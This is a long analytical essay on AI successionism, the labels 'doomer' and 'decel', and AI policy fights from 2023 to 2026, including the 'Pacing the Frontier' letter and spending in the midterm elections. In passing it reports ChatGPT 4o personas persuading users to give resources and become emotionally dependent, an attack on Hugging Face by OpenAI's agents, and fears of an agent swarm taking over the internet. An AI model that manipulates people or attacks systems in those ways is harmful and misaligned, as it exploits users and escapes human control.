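Nate Soares shares the hope of people like Page that strange new minds will flourish in their own way, but he says this hope is itself a human value. An AI wouldn't acquire that value just by being intelligent, and without it the AI would have no reason to let other kinds of mind flourish, including other AIs. So anyone who wants a varied and joyful future full of AIs needs to solve the alignment problem first.

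### Whose permission would it need?

Jan Kulveit, who also criticized Bostrom's surgery comparison, makes the most extensive case against successionism on grounds of consent. In an appendix to his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants AI to inherit it instead would have to use force or trickery. He also thinks that people alive now have no right to make such a large decision for everyone who might live later.

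Kulveit objects even to a peaceful handover by majority vote, because a majority today can't speak for later generations. He allows that a much wiser humanity might choose one after long reflection, but says we are nowhere near the limits of how wise people can become, individually or together.

He accuses successionists of conflating the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable with the bolder claim that the successions likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. Moravec and Faggella offer reasons for the modest claim, but companies racing to release products give no reason to believe the bolder one.

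Kulveit also warns against treating persuasion as a sign of moral progress. He writes that readers probably wouldn't want ChatGPT's 4o model to run the future, yet some of the characters it adopts already persuade people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and argue for AI rights. A system that persuades people to step aside may simply be good at persuasion. For the same reason, a vote in favour of succession would be weak evidence that succession is good if AIs had helped with the campaign.

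His argument about ancestors is less convincing. He writes that going extinct would betray the generations who suffered and sacrificed to get us here. Those generations also wanted their descendants to keep their religions and obey their kings, and few people feel bound by those wishes.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Most of Kulveit's essay explains why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the argument that much more powerful minds would be hard to control, yet they work to create them, and nearly everyone wants to see themselves as good. It is also sad to expect machines to make human skill and judgement unnecessary, and frightening to think about extinction. Because technology has brought prosperity for centuries, people find it hard to believe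 that it might now do the opposite.

Successionism relieves all of this discomfort. If AI is our rightful heir, its builders are heroes on the right side of history, and the future will be good. Kulveit expects people to assemble the belief from ideas already in circulation. Contempt for humans as mere apes makes being replaced seem less sad, the fight against racism makes defending humanity look like bigotry, and stories about progress make our replacement feel inevitable. He thinks chatbots may spread such ideas too, since a chatbot that persuades users it deserves moral concern will get more of their attention.

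This account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no data for it, and the belief is older than the situation he describes. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when hardly anyone thought AI was close enough to feel guilty about. The same kind of explanation applies to Kulveit's own side, because believing that you are among the few people trying to save the world is flattering too. Kulveit doesn't claim that the psychology of successionists refutes their view, and he argues against it separately.

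He also includes a passage from Andreessen's manifesto among the raw materials for successionism, because it imitates the Italian Futurist Filippo Marinetti's celebration of force. The passage does imitate Marinetti, but in it Andreessen also declares that humans will always be the masters of technology, which is the opposite of what successionists believe.

### The accelerationists' defence

Andreessen's manifesto is the best evidence that a person can be an accelerationist and a humanist. He writes that the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and he describes technology as "the glory of human ambition and achievement", as Fortune quoted. He also hopes for a planet of 50 billion people, which someone tired of humans would hardly want. The critics' best evidence against him is that he named Verdon and bayeslord as his first two patron saints, but this shows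 poor judgement about allies, or perhaps a careless reading of the *Notes*, more than a wish to replace people.

Verdon is harder to classify. He has denied wanting human extinction and thinks there is almost no chance that AI will cause it, partly because he trusts markets to favour a future with more conscious life. Someone who believes this can push for faster AI development and still care whether people die. Safety advocates may think the belief is reckless, but if it is wrong, they should criticise it as a factual mistake.

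Verdon's own statements make the denial harder to believe. In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he wrote, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us," and contrasted this with people who build an artificial god in the human image. In the interview that Lex Fridman published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he measured a civilisation's progress by the energy it can use. A civilisation of machines with no humans could score very highly on that measure.

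Yet Reason also asked him whether people need a "Second Amendment for AI", a right to own AI modelled on the American right to own guns. Verdon supports the idea because he fears that a government or a few companies will control everyone else's access to AI. This fear makes sense only if he expects humans to be around and cares how free they are, so his politics are much more humanist than his cosmology.

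### How common is successionism?

Nobody has published a careful estimate of how many e/acc supporters accept the extinction of humanity. In December 2023, one critic of e/acc put the share at perhaps 15%, citing surveys of people who put the label in their Twitter profiles. Respondents to such surveys are self-selected, and people on Twitter often choose the most provocative answer for fun, so the true share could be much lower. Even if the figure is right, about 85% of the people who used the label rejected the view.

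Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who coined the word "successionism", estimated that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had discussed extinction with thought human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5% thought it would be a good thing. He was working from memory, and people who agree to discuss extinction with a safety researcher aren't a typical sample.

Headlines tend to go further than either estimate. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price describes people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore himself says they want to create AI whatever happens and would accept it eliminating us. This is alarming, but it isn't the same as hoping for that outcome, which is what the headline claims.

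Even a small number of people with this view could do harm. A few thousand people do most of the work on the leading AI models, and a handful of executives decide what to build. If 5% of them didn't care whether humans survived, they could have far more influence than a much larger group of the public who felt the same way.

### The transhumanists among the accusers

Many safety advocates can't object to posthuman descendants, because they want to have such descendants or become posthuman themselves. In his first paper on existential risk, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as a disaster. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes his 2006 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", in which the reader has just turned 170 and feels stronger than ever. Musk, who objected strongly to Page, told the court that his brain-chip company Neuralink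 aimed at "AI-human symbiosis", according to Roytburg.

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch treated transhumanists and the environmentalists who would welcome human extinction as two versions of the same revolt. Ćirković (2026) calls this symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of Kirsch's book and another by Adam Becker. Ćirković once edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but the distinction is sound because transhumanists want people to have more life and ability, while antihumanists want there to be no people.

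Religious humanists oppose changing the species. Vox contrasts the successionists with Pope Leo, who wrote in an encyclical that our duty is "to remain profoundly human". Vox takes this to mean that we should use technology to cure disease but not to enhance the species. It finds this position inadequate because humans have always changed themselves. Farming, for example, altered the shape of our jaws. Safety advocates who accept Bostrom's hopes for enhancing the species can't use the Pope's argument against Verdon.

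| | Should humans become something else? | Would a future without humans be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo | No | No |
| Andreessen | Not his concern | No, because he wants machines to serve people |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Yes, if they choose to | Only if people had chosen to become something else |
| Sutton | Yes, probably | Yes, though he wants change to be voluntary |
| Faggella | Yes | Yes, if the successor is worthy |
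| Verdon and bayeslord in the *Notes* | Yes, at least for some | They don't rule it out |

In the first column, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are closer to Verdon than to the Pope. The second column separates people who would leave the decision to those it affects from people who would accept a successor that nobody chose. Most accelerationists are in the same group as the safety advocates, but they disagree with them about how likely AI is to take the decision away.

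## What effect have these labels had in politics?

Since 2023, officials, investors and company staff have used words like "doomer" and "decel" in arguments over decisions, several of which went the accelerationists' way. That doesn't show that the words helped, because a politician who calls someone a doomer while rejecting a rule might have rejected it anyway. Better evidence would be a decision-maker who changed course because of the label or gave it as a reason.

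### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called for a six-month pause and for governments to step in if the laboratories refused. It drew 31,810 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute ended its letter by writing that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI" and proposing "a long AI summer", in which people would benefit from existing systems while society adapted. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the signatories had turned against technology, although they did want one kind of work to stop.

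No leading laboratory announced the pause the letter called for. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Elon Musk signed it, then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic didn't pause either, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

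That is a technical reason, and competition between the companies would probably have been enough without it. There is no sign that any laboratory dropped plans to pause because its staff were called Luddites.

### Was Altman's dismissal a "decel" coup?

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Eight hours later a young AI entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, called this "the doomer terrorist opening salvo", Dodds reported. Marc Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" and Guillaume Verdon wrote, "No one will trust doomers ever again."

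The accelerationists had some grounds for suspicion. Two of the four directors who voted Altman out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, which annoyed Altman. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, had said in September that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two.

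But Shear also said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. Toner gave examples in 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who also voted to remove Altman, testified in 2025 about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other.

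The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the directors who dismissed Altman and the company that reinstated him agree on this point, though on little else. The directors' concern about safety was mainly that they could not supervise it if Altman withheld information from them.

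Altman returned within five days because nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Their jobs, their shares and their loyalty to him were reason enough, without any theory about decels. The story of a coup may have done more harm after his return, by turning a dispute about honesty into one about fanaticism. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and people have since cited the affair as an example of what effective altruists do with power.

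### "Hand-wringing about safety"

Vice President JD Vance made the most official statement of the accelerationist mood at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also told governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

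Vance's speech announced a policy that was already in place. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, three weeks before Vance spoke. The clearest case of officials acting on the word "safety" came in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's work changed less than its name, since it continued to test AI models for security risks.

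David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI from January 2025 to March 2026, used "doomer" while in office. In August 2025 he posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's AI had raced ahead of the others by improving itself. The leading models were close together at the time, so he had a point, but only about that one forecast. Sacks didn't dismiss every fear about AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile, quotes him on a podcast in May 2025 calling loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about". He objected that companies hyped them beyond the evidence.

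The same month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the opposition, wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations, and many governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their powers. Few of them were thinking about extinction, so calling them "doomers" would have been inaccurate and would not have won back many votes.

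In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the stated grounds that fifty different sets of rules would hold back American companies. Sacks helped to shape that policy, and his contempt for doomers may have made him keener on it. But businesses have long lobbied for one national rule instead of fifty, even in industries that nobody expects to cause human extinction, so the "doomer" label isn't needed to explain the order.

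### A "decel president"

The insult has also been used against politicians whom accelerationists supported. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that effective accelerationists have repeatedly hurt their own cause. Andreessen endorsed Trump in July 2024, partly over AI policy. Trump's tariffs of April 2025 raised the price of imported steel and electrical equipment, which data centres need, and his budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half.

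Whether "decel" fits Trump depends on the definition. He has never feared that technology is moving too fast, so he isn't a decel by Cambridge Dictionary's definition. Noah Smith's broader test is whether a person's policies slow progress, whatever their intent, and taxing imported machinery and cutting basic research would count.

The administration soon exempted computers and chips from the main tariffs, and Congress refused most of the science cuts. Companies had complained about prices and universities about lost grants, and these complaints are more likely explanations for the decisions than online insults.

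### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked Americans about slowing AI since the pause letter appeared, and the answers depend partly on the question:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, more than 20,000 adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a mention of the open letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023, about 2,400 adults | Support or oppose a pause on AI research, in more neutral wording | 51% support, 25% oppose |
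| Gallup, April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |

Gallup's question is the most useful because it includes a tradeoff. It still combines extinction with leaked passwords, and it leaves out delayed cures and losing ground to China, the two downsides accelerationists care about most. Including them might change the results. But with margins this wide, accelerationists who treat "decels" as a small sect are probably wrong about how many people share the sect's conclusion, though perhaps not about how many share its reasons.

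These polls also show little sign that the labels changed public opinion. Most people wanted AI development to slow down before "decel" became common, and most still preferred rules to faster development two years later.

### The builders ask for restraint

At the end of July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for restraint, which had over 1,100 signatures at launch. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that alarm over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents later merged with anger over data centres, and that people on the left who had seen AI risk as company marketing started to take it seriously.

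Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and he said it did not mean halting training. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

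1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company with nearly the same access as its staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought that one or two extra years before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used them well.

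He also answered the argument that delaying AI kills people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself had an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which makes it hard to call him a Luddite. He wrote that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation despite accusations of "doomerism", which suggests the label hadn't deterred him.

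Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he added that pacing did not mean "stopping", and that AI should move more slowly than it could because safety work is expensive. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), reshared an interview in which he had suggested that rival companies review each other's models before release.

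Musk's career is a good test of the labels. Voters in ITIF's 2015 poll gave the Luddite Award to a group of alarmists that included him, and in 2023 he signed the letter asking for frontier AI development to slow down. Between those events and since, he helped found two AI companies, one of which was competing at the frontier when he signed. Anyone who had taken the award as a sign that he would not build AI would have been wrong both times. He does have a commercial reason to want the leading companies to slow down, but in Yandle's terms that makes him a bootlegger, not an enemy of technology.

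### How accelerationists answered

Few of the best-known replies called Amodei a Luddite. His opponents mostly accused him of greed or of playing politics, charges that are easier to make against the head of a leading AI company.

Sacks responded to the call for a slowdown by writing, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down whenever they liked because they set the pace at the frontier, and that they had a business reason to do so, since they could face enormous lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. If they insisted on regulation first, he wrote, that would prove the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

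This is a sharper answer than "decel" because it leaves both sides agreeing that a company with a dangerous model should slow down, and disagreeing only about whether that takes a law. Amodei argues that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Sacks accepts the same reasoning about countries. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said of China, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He didn't explain why the reasoning wouldn't also apply to American companies.

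Sacks also asked why Amodei was running an AI company if he thought AI might end humanity, and told him to make it safe or "step aside". Many safety advocates have asked the same question. Amodei answers in his essay that if careful people refuse to build AI, authoritarian governments may get it first. Sacks himself worries about AI escaping its makers, as Yudkowsky does, though Yudkowsky would put it differently. Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks as saying that a company which trains a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, would have "a recipe for Frankenstein".

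Other technology executives put the charge of self-interest in their own ways:

- Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the big laboratories' request for an exception to competition law "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had said days before the essay that laboratories stressed security risks because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked.
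- Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block accepted independent evaluation but not limits negotiated by the leaders. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

Critics of accelerationism made a similar objection. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't want the industry to police itself and thinks regulation can push companies in a better direction, whereas Sacks wants them to slow down without it.

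*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) replied in accelerationist terms, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This resembles Jason Crawford's view that safety is part of progress. Investors seemed unsure how much would change. Several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8% after the essay, while the analyst Gene Munster compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200.

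### Trump's vow

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports him saying that whoever wins with AI wins. According to the headline, he called those who want a slowdown "a negative force". He also called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

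He made the promise the day Amodei, Musk and other executives came to lunch at the White House. That day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI, which had just halted the release of a new model, was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Trump then announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would accept internal and external reviews. "They understand that they have to self-police," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

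Trump endorsed a weak version of Amodei's first step within about two weeks of calling the fear a hoax, so his hostile words didn't prevent that. They also don't seem to explain why he refused to go further, since he kept giving another reason, the race with China. When he discussed a channel the two governments had agreed to set up for AI incidents, he said he hadn't wanted to do anything "because we're leading".

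### Money in the midterm elections

Both sides also took the dispute to voters through television ads. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules for AI, started in August 2025. It reported raising $125 million in the second half of that year, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

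These are the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Its candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

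The label "decel" fits Public First badly. Its co-founder Brad Carson is the former congressman who told Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". They disagree mainly over rules, and the biggest dispute is still whether a national law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

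Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June, although his side spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him. Leading the Future could present his defeat as a warning to other politicians, but it is poor evidence that spending wins elections. The 41 winning candidates it backed are also weak evidence of its influence, because many of them were running in safe seats. In Florida, it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

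The victory over Bores lost the network some support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. These retreats by the accelerationists are better evidence of reputation changing decisions than any effect of the labels "doomer" or "decel".

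Democrats won in November, many of them after campaigning against technology companies. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit-poll finding that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. These figures don't mean AI decided the election, since voters may have had several major factors, and HR NEWS reported just beforehand that they didn't yet rank AI high among their concerns. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, also describe national conditions that strongly disfavoured Republicans, whom tech donors had mostly supported. Andreessen and Horowitz had contributed $116 million in all.

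Much of this anger was about data centres, jobs and the power of billionaires. Some voters who share it fit the accelerationists' meaning of "decel" better than Amodei does, because they object to data centres and AI products as well as to the risk of catastrophe. By the autumn safety advocates had allies they hadn't chosen, though Sun said some had hesitated to work with politicians like Bernie Sanders or broadcasters like Tucker Carlson because they feared a mass movement would be destructive.

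### New names by December

Accelerationists had also changed their favourite target. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #189* that opponents were attacking anybody connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists, to make the cause look partisan. He is a target of these attacks, so his account isn't neutral. In the same newsletter he called Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead AI policy "a great relief", which suggests that the administration's appointments were less hostile than its language.

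By late November senators were calling for action on AI, and the country had a national policy on screening orders of genetic material, the sort of defence Buterin wants. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had proposed a technical measure companies could use to pace themselves. By then critics had given Anthropic another label, "Handoverism", meaning that it planned to hand power to AI. Amodei replied at length, while Mowshowitz thought the company had no plan at all. On 1 December Freedom Bunker was still praising Sacks for seeing through Anthropic's "fearmongering". Within a week, critics had accused the company both of exaggerating AI's danger and of planning to hand power to it.
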